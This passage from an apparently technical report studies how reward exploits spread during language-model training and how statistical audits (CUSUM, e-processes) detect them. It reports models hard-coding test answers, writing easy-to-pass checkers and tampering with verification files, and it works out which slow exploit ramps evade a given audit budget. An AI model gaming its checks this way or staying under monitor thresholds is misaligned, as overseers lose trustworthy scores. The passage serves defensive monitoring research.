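A rare exploit earns few rewards, so it grows slowly at first. Growth slows again once the exploit is nearly universal, because few other answers remain for it to displace. Moya and colleagues express this as an equation. If q is the share of exploits among accepted answers, then

dq/dt = q(1 − q) · v

where v is the speed at which the log-odds of an exploit, log(q/(1 − q)), increase. If v is constant, the solution is the logistic curve, the standard S shape:

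q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−v(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the step at which q reaches 50%.

In general v changes during training. With p for the share of all answers that the checker accepts, Moya and colleagues derive

v = p(1 − p) · (L + qB)

B measures how differently exploits and correct answers respond to training, and is never negative. L is positive if the updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over exploits. Because qB increases with q, an exploit can accelerate its own growth.

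A negative L can create a tipping point. If L and B stayed fixed, exploits would decline while their share was below −L/B and grow above it (own calculation). This might explain why self-praise, which rarely accompanied good answers, took hold so late in both CHERRL runs, but nobody has measured L in those runs. The derivation also omits the randomness of sampled answers, which matters most when an exploit is rare.

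The HealthBench lexical exploit fits the logistic curve closely. Its log-odds increased by 0.098 per step between 20% and 40%, and by 0.101 between 40% and 60%. At that speed, growth from 10% to 90% takes about 44 steps. The format exploit's log-odds increased by 0.005 per step between 20% and 25%, but by only 0.003 between 25% and 30% (own calculation), so it does not fit the curve and looks more like a ramp that was already flattening.

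Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows how an exploit's starting frequency affects the slow early phase. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, based on 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Expected uses per step at the start | Average rise in log-odds per step |
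|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

For the two most common words in the table, the log-odds rose at nearly the same speed, as a logistic curve predicts. The rarer words took longer than that speed implies, probably because many early steps contained no example to reinforce. Even so, "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100, so rarity delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. The lowest frequencies are rough. They are all multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

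In related runs on structured writing tasks, Prime Intellect describes exploit use staying flat, then rising from near zero to about half of all answers in roughly 20 steps, and then saturating. The exploit reached 50% after 38 steps when the legitimate task was nearly impossible, but after 77 steps when the policy could still improve at that task.

A ramp approximates the middle of an S-curve well. Between 20% and 80%, a logistic curve stays within 5 percentage points of a straight line, but below about 10% its growth is closer to exponential. With one audit label every ten steps, only about four labels would fall within the 44-step rise of the lexical exploit, so the rise would look almost like a jump in the labels. With one label per step, the rise would last for 44 labels, nearly as many as CUSUM needs to detect a jump of half a noise unit with a false-alarm interval of 10,000. The alarm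 might then come while the exploit was still spreading.

### Variation between repeated runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers contain an exploit. This onset comes later than CHERRL's, and the gap is wider when the exploit grows slowly. The HealthBench lexical exploit took about 14 steps to go from 20% to 50% of high-scoring answers. At the format exploit's pace, the same rise would take about 420 steps (own calculation).

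The experiments covered 325 runs in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show it, so the model could write its own version that was easy to pass. In the other 20, code could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers.

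Onset varied considerably between runs that differed only in random seed. For each of eight training recipes, the researchers repeatedly split ten runs of the larger model into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. One recipe with a lower learning rate showed no difference, probably because most of its runs never reached 50% and the researchers counted the final step as the onset for those runs.

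Chance in the early phase is a likely cause of the variation. When an exploit appears less than once per step, a few lucky samples can shift the whole curve earlier. An average of ten steep curves that begin at different steps rises gradually, so a published chart of average exploit rates can look like a ramp even if every run was close to a jump.

The recipe mattered as well:

- **Learning rate:** changing it altered the onset even with the same starting model.
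- **Answers per prompt:** sampling more of them could bring the onset forward, since the policy is more likely to find a rare exploit early.
- **Prompt order:** starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

A higher exploit rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of correct answers and exploits for each prompt. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. It predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error from using five real runs. They also used it to choose four prompt orders, which delayed the onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. The growth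 pattern thus seems to carry over between the two model sizes, at least for the same problems and loophole.

### Other recorded curves

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three planted weaknesses. The pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Over the last 60 steps, the exploit rate rose by roughly one percentage point per step to nearly 65%. Before that, a growing share of programs passed the weak tests but only part of the full ones. The researchers do not count these programs as exploits, but the programs would still widen the gap between the weak and full test scores, so a stream of gap measurements could start to rise before the exploit rate does.

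Exploit rates can also stop rising well below 100%. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could solve arithmetic puzzles honestly or tamper with the files that checked them. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which involved tampering, before reinforcement learning. Two of them later reached exploit rates of 80% to 90%, while two others stayed below 20%. In a smaller experiment with 5% tampering in the imitation data, two models levelled off at about 19% and 40%. Exploitation began earlier when the share of tampering was larger.

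Of these experiments, growth was slowest where researchers had trouble producing exploits at all. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. In the run shown, the gap between a weak checker and a secure one grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine but faulty solutions that the weak checker accepted, so a slow rise in the gap does not necessarily mean that the policy has found an exploit.

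A later EleutherAI experiment replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. The exploit rate rose from 0.03% to 61%, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This S-shaped growth can therefore occur without learning from rewards.

Older experiments with learned reward models, which predict human preferences, mostly show gradual change. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a finding by Gao and colleagues that true quality first rises and then falls as training moves the policy further from its starting point.

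OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of slow growth in released models. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff did not consider this especially alarming and traced the cause only several model releases later. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which outputs containing these metaphors became training data, which strengthened the habit.

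Fixed baselines, discussed earlier, can miss growth across releases. If each training run begins with the habit slightly stronger, a baseline taken at the start of the run will already include that increase. Random sampling can also miss an exploit concentrated in one type of output. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. A random audit of 300 responses would include only about seven or eight from that personality (own calculation).

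### Limits of small models and planted flaws

Most runs with step-by-step figures use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Exploit growth rates in these runs depend on the learning rate and the number of answers per step, so a rise that takes 18 steps in one experiment could take many more or fewer in a large production run. Results also vary by model family. Khalifa and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did not adopt the exploit even after seeing examples, while other models of similar size did.

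Planted flaws skew the results in a different way, because researchers usually choose features that a policy can find within an affordable run and reward them generously. In CHERRL, the bonus added half a point to a clean score between 0 and 1. Natural biases may be weaker, and a policy may exploit several at once. If several exploits each spread quickly but began at different times, their combined effect on the gap could look like a ramp. CHERRL cannot test this, because each run had only one planted bias. One slow exploit out of six also does not indicate how common ramps are in practice, since the researchers chose the features.

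CHERRL's gap is also much less noisy than one an auditor would see, because it consists only of the planted bonus. When two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. The gaps that mark the onset of an exploit are about the same size, 0.08 to 0.12, so an auditor would need many labels to detect a gap that CHERRL shows directly.

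## Experiments with budgeted audits and changing judges

An auditor has to infer how an exploit grows from a limited number of noisy observations. Recent experiments with monitors that do this mostly use e-processes instead of CUSUM. An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM threshold only sets the mean time until one. The monitors can detect modest jumps with a few hundred observations. The few tests on gradual change use ramps much steeper than the slowest recorded exploits.

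### Repeated bets against "no change"

An e-process is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that a change has happened. The gambler starts with 1 unit and chooses a bet size λ before each observation. A gap x above its normal average multiplies the wealth by 1 + λx. With λ = 0.5, a gap 0.2 above normal multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and a gap 0.2 below normal multiplies it by 0.9. The bet size may depend on earlier observations, but it must be small enough that the wealth can never be negative.

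If nothing has changed, x averages zero and every bet is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the strategy. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. Choosing when to quit cannot make fair bets profitable, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the expectation above 1. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, which is called Ville's inequality. This limit covers the whole run, so a developer can check the wealth after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α without raising the chance of a false alarm above α.

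For normal observations, multiplying the wealth by e^ℓ(x) is also a fair bet, because the likelihood ratio has a mean of 1 before the change. The logarithm of the wealth is the running sum of log-likelihood ratios, without CUSUM's restarts. An alarm with α = 5% requires log 20 = 3.0 units of evidence, compared with a threshold of b = 9.21 for a CUSUM with γ = 10,000. But without restarts, the gambler also has to win back everything lost before the change.

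The form of the bet matters when observations vary much less than their range allows. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) analyses a version of the bet that uses only the range D of the observations. A test with this bet needs at least D² · log(1/α)/(2m²) observations to detect an average shift of m. Gaps between −1 and 1 have D = 2, so detecting a shift of 0.1 would take at least about 600 observations. With the noise unit of 0.20 assumed earlier, the same shift is half a noise unit (δ = 0.5), and the 2b/δ² law with b = 3.0 gives 24 observations (own calculation). The multiplying bet 1 + λx can take advantage of the low noise, and the experiments below use bets of this kind.

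### Detecting a new version of the judge

Li used an e-process to detect changes in a judge that grades a deployed product. The developer sets aside a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, and the current judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals. The e-process bets on the gap between the new score and the human label.

Each stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. Li repeated each main experiment with 60 random seeds. The items came from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant answers, and TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries. The monitor placed separate bets on rises and falls for each grading criterion, making ten bets on HelpSteer2 and eight on TL;DR. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, it raised an alarm only when one bet's wealth reached 100 on HelpSteer2 or 80 on TL;DR.

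One of the judge changes was a real version update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It raised scores slightly on almost every criterion, by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on the anchor budget. The number of re-scorings was calculated for this report, and the delays are medians, measured in items.

| Anchors | Interval between re-scorings | Re-scorings after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR | Delay, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR |
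|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% | 660 / 810 |
| 150 | 8 items | 113 | 62% | 38% | 652 / 516 |
| 200 | 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% | 498 / 555 |

With the largest budget, the median delay of 498 items on HelpSteer2 corresponds to about 100 re-scorings, roughly what the theory of jumps predicts. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.20, a shift of 0.072 would be 0.36 standard deviations, and a test given both values in advance would need about 71 observations to gather log 100 = 4.6 units of evidence (own calculation).

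The other real change was a stricter prompt for the same model. It lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors, the median delays fell to 370 and 205 items, or about 74 and 41 re-scorings.

The powerful version of the whole system uses a cheap judge on every item, the strong judge on 30% of items, and an anchor re-scoring for every fifth item. It cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. A version with anchors as sparse as those in the table's first row cost 21% as much as full strong-judge scoring, but it missed most declines in the product. These costs cover only model calls. At Li's price of $0.00156 per call to the strong judge, the 240 anchor re-scorings in a stream cost about 37 cents (own calculation).

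The judge can re-score the same 200 anchors indefinitely, but an exploit monitor needs a new human label for each observation. At one label per five items, the monitor would have used about 160 labels by the median alarm for the version update on HelpSteer2 (own calculation).

### False alarms from older tests

Li also applied two older methods to the same anchor scores. One, a rolling z-test, compares the average gap in a recent window with the baseline after each observation, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. On streams in which nothing changed, this test raised an alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% of the time on TL;DR, compared with 3% for the e-process.

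The z-test's detection rates of 73% and 83% are therefore misleading. They match the share of runs in which the test had not raised an alarm before the change, so it eventually raised one in every run. On HelpSteer2, about 29 of the 44 apparent detections would probably have occurred without any change (own calculation). The same way of counting probably explains why Li gives the e-process a detection rate of 97% in this comparison but 100% in the results above.

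The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, accumulates deviations from the average, minus a fixed allowance. Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams in which nothing changed. Its false-alarm rates were then 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the version update in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The HelpSteer2 detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, so there is no evidence that the test detected the update on that dataset. It detected the stricter prompt in 65% of HelpSteer2 runs and 100% of TL;DR runs, and it always detected an artificial shift of −0.25. Detecting that shift on HelpSteer2 took 295 items, compared with 120 for the e-process.

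These results are strong evidence against repeated uncorrected tests but weaker evidence against CUSUM methods in general. A CUSUM designed for too large a jump misses smaller ones, so a different allowance might have narrowed the gap.

### Why frozen anchors miss exploits

All of Li's judge changes were sudden. This is realistic for a software update, but the experiments provide no evidence about how the monitor would handle a gradual change.

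Frozen anchors also miss a policy that exploits an unchanged judge, because their texts never change. Li relies on these fixed texts to tell a changed judge from a changed product. Li's companion monitor, which tracks the strong judge's scores on new items, would also miss the exploit, because it detects only falling scores and an exploit raises them.

Anchors could still help explain an alarm from fresh audit labels. If the gap rises on new outputs but not on the anchors, the outputs have changed, perhaps because of an exploit or a different mix of prompts. If both gaps rise, the judge has probably changed. Li's experiments show that this comparison needs enough anchor scores. When the judge shifted by −0.25 and only 50 anchors were re-scored every 20 items, the companion monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchors did. The system then wrongly attributed the alarm to the product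 in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and 112 of 120 TL;DR runs.

Li's results for the companion monitor are also relevant to exploits that affect only one kind of prompt. When quality fell mildly in a single topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic and criterion detected it because the other topics no longer diluted it, although each test required more evidence because all 30 shared the permitted chance of a false alarm.

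### How quiet time weakens a bet

Li's change came after at most 60 anchor re-scorings. A longer stable period before a change can weaken a betting test in two ways, depending on the test's betting rule.

A betting test that always makes the same bet loses evidence while nothing changes, just as a sum of log-likelihood ratios falls without CUSUM's restarts. It loses as much evidence per quiet observation as it gains per observation after a jump of the size it was designed for. After 200 quiet observations, it therefore needs about 200 observations after such a jump to recover (own calculation). *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst-case delay for betting tests that is proportional to log(1/α) plus the length of the quiet period.

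An adaptive bet loses less but reacts slowly. Timans and colleagues set their bet by how far the running average of all observations exceeds a permitted limit. The bet is small or zero during a quiet period, but the old observations keep the average low afterwards. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this dilution when the bet is based on a histogram of past data. With ten bins, 200 quiet observations and 50 later ones, the histogram reflects on average only about a fifth of the change (own calculation from that formula).

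### A running-mean bet on a ramp

The same dilution affects ramps, and it is easy to calculate if we ignore noise. If the current mean is μ noise units above normal, a bet of size λ adds λμ − λ²/2 to the evidence on average. The best choice, λ = μ, adds μ²/2.

Suppose a ramp starts with the first observation. At observation n the mean is βn, but the running mean is only half that, βn/2. A bet of this size adds

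(βn/2)(βn) − (βn/2)²/2 = (3/8)β²n²

which is three quarters of the β²n²/2 available. The total evidence is β²n³/8 instead of β²n³/6. Because the delay depends on the cube root of the evidence, it is (4/3)^(1/3) = 1.10 times as long, or about 10% longer.

If the ramp starts after q quiet observations, the running mean is βm²/(2(q + m)) when the ramp has lasted for m observations. Adding up the gains gives

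total evidence = β²m⁴ / (8(q + m))

After q quiet observations and m observations of the ramp, the bet therefore keeps a fraction (3/4) · m/(q + m) of the ramp's evidence. This fraction is three eighths when the ramp has lasted as long as the quiet period. For a slope of 0.01 and α = 5%, the delay is 62 observations with no quiet period, 81 after 100 quiet observations and 91 after 200, compared with 56 for a bet that always matches the ramp (own calculation).

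Noise also reduces the test's accumulated evidence, because the running mean of an unchanged stream is never exactly zero. Even if the test bets only on rises, the resulting bets lose about 1.6 units of evidence over 300 observations with no change, more than half of the 3.0 needed for an alarm (own calculation).

### Tests on gradual drift

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on several gradual changes. In one experiment, a detector had to identify images from outside a classifier's usual data, and the share of such images rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. In another, a model predicted the condition of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor slowly wore out. The betting monitors kept false alarms within their limit, while a simple running average of the errors raised too many. The product-form bet described above was the fastest of the monitors that controlled false alarms.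 Using only recent observations can shorten the delay, but Timans and colleagues warn that it also makes false alarms more likely.

Timans and colleagues count the delay from when the true error rate exceeds a limit of 10%, not from when it starts to rise. This suits a developer who tolerates some harm, but it leaves out the early part of a gradual rise, which is the hardest to detect. The monitor also received a correct label at every step, which few human audits could provide.

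Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, provide a more direct test. They simulated normal observations that began to drift after up to 4,000 observations without drift. Both tests below rank each new observation against 2,000 earlier ones and bet on the rank, with α = 5%. One makes a single series of adaptive bets, and the other also starts new series. The table gives median delays over 100 runs. The formula column applies the running-mean calculation above, without restarts or noise.

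| Quiet observations | β = 0.015, no restarts | β = 0.015, formula | β = 0.015, restarts | β = 0.05, no restarts | β = 0.05, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 47 | 65 | 33 | 31 |
| 200 | 78 | 73 | 79 | 42 | 41 |
| 600 | 98 | 93 | 81 | 57 | 44 |
| 4,000 | 179 | 145 | 88 | 126 | 47 |

The formula describes a simpler betting rule than the one Liu and colleagues used, but it comes within about 7% of the simulated delays for the slower ramp after 200 and 600 quiet observations. It is less accurate for the steeper ramp after 4,000 quiet observations, where it gives a delay of 79 and the simulated delay is 126.

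A constant bet is a poor choice on a ramp even with perfect timing. Liu and colleagues calculated which constant bet would have earned the most over the whole drift if the gambler had known when it began. With the slower ramp and no quiet period, this bet had a median delay of 76 observations, compared with 65 for the test with restarts. A very large bet is best by the end of the drift but is too large while the shift is still small.

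These ramps are steep compared with the slowest recorded exploit, the CHERRL format exploit, which increased the average gap by 0.04 in 142 steps. With one label per step and a noise unit of 0.20, its slope would be about 0.0014, a tenth of the slowest ramp in these simulations (own calculation). Liu and colleagues also state that their theory of detection delays does not directly cover gradual change, so only the simulations support the results for ramps.

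### The price of restarting

Liu and colleagues restart the test without losing its guarantee by dividing the initial unit of wealth among many gamblers. Each keeps its share until its own start time, then bets without using earlier data. The total still starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The gambler who starts when the change occurs has lost nothing before then, but has only a small share to bet.

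In their scheme, the gambler who starts at observation 300 gets a share of about 1/14,000 and so needs an extra 9.6 units of evidence. The one who starts at observation 4,000 needs an extra 12.9 (own calculation from their formula). The delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet time. Liu and colleagues prove that any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm has at least logarithmic growth, because it must become stricter over time.

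When the length of the run is known, equal shares require less evidence for most start times, and Ding and colleagues recommend them in the absence of other information. With 300 labels, each share is 1/300, which adds 5.7 units to the 3.0 needed for α = 5%. The total of 8.7 is close to the 9.21 that guarantees a γ of 10,000 for CUSUM, so the e-process with restarts needs about as much evidence as the classical test.

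Restarts therefore offer little benefit in a short audit. For a slope of 0.01, a restarted running-mean bet with equal shares takes about 89 observations. The ordinary running-mean bet is faster unless the quiet period lasts longer than about 170 labels (own calculation, which ignores noise and the winnings of gamblers who start at nearby times). In simulations by Liu and colleagues, restarts likewise made almost no difference after 200 quiet observations, but they halved the delay after 4,000.

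Another kind of restart does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a new gambler enters at every step with one unit of wealth. The combined wealth follows the same recursion as the Shiryaev-Roberts test. If the baseline is known, raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α guarantees a mean of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the baseline from a calibration set and report good control of false alarms with as few as 30 examples. That is encouraging for audits with few labels, but an average of 30 observations has a standard error of 0.18 noise units, which is too large for a test designed to detect much smaller shifts.

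Simulation can also lower the alarm threshold, because the threshold from Ville's inequality covers the worst case and is often stricter than a particular test needs. Ding and colleagues run the test on many streams without a change, record the highest wealth in each, and set the threshold so that only a share α of the streams exceed it. The guarantee holds only for the length of run they simulated. On a ramp, halving a threshold of 20 lowers the required evidence from 3.0 to 2.3 and shortens the delay by only about 8% (own calculation).

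### A proposal for clinical audits

In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (November 2026), Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a monitor closer to what exploit detection requires. Clinicians would review a random sample of new cases, and a CUSUM chart or a sequential likelihood-ratio test would track how often they disagreed with the judge.

Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that writes notes of medical visits. If the judge overlooks missing instructions, such as when to seek emergency care, training on its scores may make these omissions more common while the scores hold steady. They therefore recommend combining fixed reference cases with fresh clinical review. They also want the judge's verdict hidden from reviewers. In a mammography study they cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced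 radiologists. If the judge's verdict influenced the audit labels, the gap between the two would look smaller than it is.

Detecting a change could take many reviews. If the rate of disagreement jumped from 10% to 20%, each review would add 0.044 units of evidence on average, and the b/D law gives a delay of about 207 reviews for γ = 10,000 (own calculation). Disagreement among clinicians would add noise. In one audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

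Counting disagreements also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of notes and wrongly fails another 5%. If an exploit changes these rates to 9% and 1%, the disagreement rate stays at 10%, but the average difference between judge and clinician scores (judge minus clinician) rises by 0.08 on a pass-fail scale (own calculation). The CUSUM chart of disagreements would stay flat, while a chart of the score difference would rise.

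## How slow is too slow at a given audit budget

A test is no longer useful in practice on a ramp if the expected alarm comes after the run ends, after the false-alarm interval, or after the harm passes a stated limit. Each condition rules out a different range of slopes, and some limits on harm rule out fast ramps instead of slow ones.

### When an alarm comes too late

With n audit labels left when a ramp starts, an alarm is expected before the run ends only if the ramp's slope is at least √(6b/n³), the same limit as for a search window of n observations. With γ = 10,000 and 300 labels, a ramp at this limit has a slope of 0.0014 and reaches a height of √(6b/n), or 0.43 noise units, by the end of the run. Slower ramps end lower, so the budget also limits how high a ramp is likely to climb without an alarm (own calculation).

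An audit of a deployed model has no end date, so the false-alarm interval γ limits how slow a ramp the test can usefully detect. If a ramp takes longer than γ to detect, a false alarm will usually come first. This happens for slopes below about 0.0002 when γ = 1,000, and below 0.000007 when γ = 10,000 (own calculation).

If the developer measures harm by the ramp's height and sets a limit of H, the alarm comes too late when the slope β is more than H³/(6b), because the height at the alarm is (6bβ)^(1/3). With H = 0.5 and γ = 10,000, this threshold is 0.0023. In a run with 300 labels, ramps with slopes below 0.0017 never reach the limit, so the test prevents a breach only for slopes between 0.0017 and 0.0023.

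A limit on the total excess reward has the opposite effect. If the audited outputs may accumulate at most C noise units of excess, the alarm comes too late when the slope β is below (6b)²/(8C³), which is 0.00038 for C = 100 (own calculation). The excess over all outputs is 256 times as large, because only one answer in 256 is audited.

### The smallest ramp that a budget can detect

If the ramp starts with the first of n evenly spread labels and ends at a height of M, its slope is M/n and its total evidence is

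β²n³/6 = nM²/6

A jump to M at the first label would provide nM²/2, so a ramp needs three times as many labels as a jump to the same final height.

The required evidence depends on the permitted errors. For a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the threshold is again 3.0. When a ramp is present and the test knows its start and slope, the evidence at the end of the run is normally distributed with a mean of E = nM²/6 and a variance of 2E. To exceed 3.0 in 90% of runs, it must satisfy

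E − 1.28·√(2E) = 3.0

which gives E = 8.2 and M = √(49/n). The table applies this to four budgets (own calculation). Heights are in noise units.

| Labels n | Jump at the first label | Ramp, start and slope known | Slope of that ramp, per label | Ramp, start and slope unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.0070 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.00063 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.000078 | 0.20 |
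| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.000007 | 0.09 |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the smallest detectable final height and cuts the smallest detectable slope per label to an eighth. Most of the reduction in slope comes from spreading the ramp over more labels. The smallest detectable slope per training step only halves if the run's length is fixed.

The last column assumes that the test divides its initial stake among 40 bets, one for each combination of ten start times and four slopes. Each bet then needs log 40 = 3.7 more units of evidence, which raises the smallest detectable height by 28%. Ten start times are enough because ramps with similar starts look almost the same. If a ramp lasts the whole run, getting its start wrong by 5% of the run loses only 0.2% of the evidence. If each slope is twice the one before, four of them cover a sixteenfold range. A separate bet for every possible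 start would raise the smallest detectable height even more, from 0.07 to 0.11 with 10,000 labels and a known slope (own calculation).

A late start makes a ramp harder to detect than an unknown start time does. If the ramp starts halfway through the run, only half of the labels fall on it, so to be detected it must end 41% higher and rise 2.8 times as steeply as a ramp that starts at the beginning.

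### Why more audits shorten the delay so little

Developers care about the delay in training steps, which they can shorten by auditing more outputs per step. Let r be the number of labels per step and B the slope per step in noise units. The slope per label is B/r, and the cube-root law becomes

delay in steps ≈ (6b/(rB²))^(1/3)

As noted earlier, halving the delay takes eight times as many labels for a ramp but only twice as many for a jump.

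Suppose an auditor and the judge each pass or fail one output per step and disagree on 16% of them, equally often in each direction. Each gap is then 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average gap rises by 0.01 for each percentage point of outputs that an exploit turns from a fail into a pass. The two growth rates below, 0.4 and 0.07 percentage points per step, match the fast and slow exploits that Wang and colleagues recorded among high-scoring answers. With b = 9.21, the expected delays in steps are as follows (own calculation).

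| Labels per step | Ramp, 0.4 points per step | Ramp, 0.07 points per step | Jump of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 164 | 525 | 589 |
| 1 | 82 | 262 | 74 |
| 8 | 41 | 131 | 9 |

With one label per step, the fast exploit has spread to about 33% of outputs by the time the alarm goes off, and the slow one to about 18%. In a run of 300 steps, the expected alarm for the slow exploit comes before the end only if the exploit starts in the first 38 steps.

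The actual delays could be shorter or longer than these. Noise often makes real alarms come earlier than the law predicts. But the bonus in Wang and colleagues' experiments was only half a point, and at half the slope, the delays with one label per step would be 130 and 416 steps.

When an exploit grows gradually, auditing more outputs per step also uses more labels before the alarm. At eight per step, the fast exploit takes 328 labels to detect instead of 82, whereas a sudden jump takes the same number at any audit rate. The extra labels are more worthwhile if the developer cares about total harm, because halving the delay on a ramp cuts the total excess reward before the alarm to a quarter.

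Scoring each output on several criteria can provide more evidence without more outputs. In Cao and colleagues' theory, streams with independent noise are equivalent to a single stream whose squared slope is the sum of their squared slopes. Four criteria that drift equally would therefore shorten the delay by 37%, the same reduction as from collecting four times as many labels (own calculation). The gain is probably smaller in practice, because a rater's errors on different criteria are unlikely to be independent.

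### Steady audits or a late comparison

When reward exploitation increases steadily, the total evidence of it grows with the cube of time, so almost half comes from the last fifth of the labels. This suggests saving labels for the end.

If the baseline is known exactly and all n labels come from the end of the run, every observation has a mean of M. The evidence is then nM²/2, the same as for a jump at the start and three times as much as from evenly spread labels. Raising the audit rate in proportion to the step number gives evidence between the two, nM²/4.

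An auditor who doesn't know the baseline has to spend some of the labels on it. Suppose that a share f of the labels falls evenly along the ramp and the rest on outputs from before it. If the test estimates the baseline and the slope together, the evidence is

nM²(f/3 − f²/4)/2

The evidence is largest when f = 2/3, where it equals nM²/18. An unknown baseline therefore triples the number of labels that a steady audit needs, even with the best division. Comparing the start with the end works best with half of the labels at each, which gives evidence of nM²/8.

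The next table gives the smallest final height detectable with 500 labels, using a single test at the end of the run with a 5% false-alarm chance and 90% power (own calculation).

| Timing of the audits | Baseline known | Baseline estimated from the same 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly along the ramp | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| At the end of the run | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The 0.23 here is lower than the 0.31 in the earlier table because this test checks the data only once. A test that can raise an alarm after any label requires about 1.9 times as many labels.

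A late comparison detects smaller changes than a steady audit, but it cannot stop a run early. A steady audit would raise an alarm about the fast exploit in the example above after about 82 steps, while the exploit could spread for most of the run before a single comparison at step 300. Late comparisons therefore suit decisions about whether to release a model, and steady audits suit decisions about whether to continue training.

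Developers can partly avoid the choice by saving outputs from every step so that they can buy labels for them later. If the gap is wider in the last outputs than in the first, labels on outputs from the middle of the run can show when it began to widen. It is best for the same raters to score old and new outputs in one session, without knowing which are which, so that a change in their standards is not mistaken for an exploit.

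Li could compute the baseline for the fixed anchor set without sampling error, because the original judge had scored every anchor. A baseline for fresh outputs does have sampling error, but the developer can generate as many outputs as they want from the initial policy before training starts, so only the price of labels limits the size of the baseline sample.

A test can also determine when to audit. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) developed a version of CUSUM that skips some observations when the data so far suggest no change. It performed significantly better than skipping observations by coin toss. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that a related test, which assumes a probability distribution for the time of the change, had a delay within 10% of that of full sampling while using fewer than half as many observations before the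 change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) extended the approach to changes whose exact form is unknown, provided the possible forms include a least favourable one.

The theory behind the modified CUSUM assumes a sudden change. If the change is gradual, the test would probably skip some early observations, but this should do little harm because they provide little evidence.

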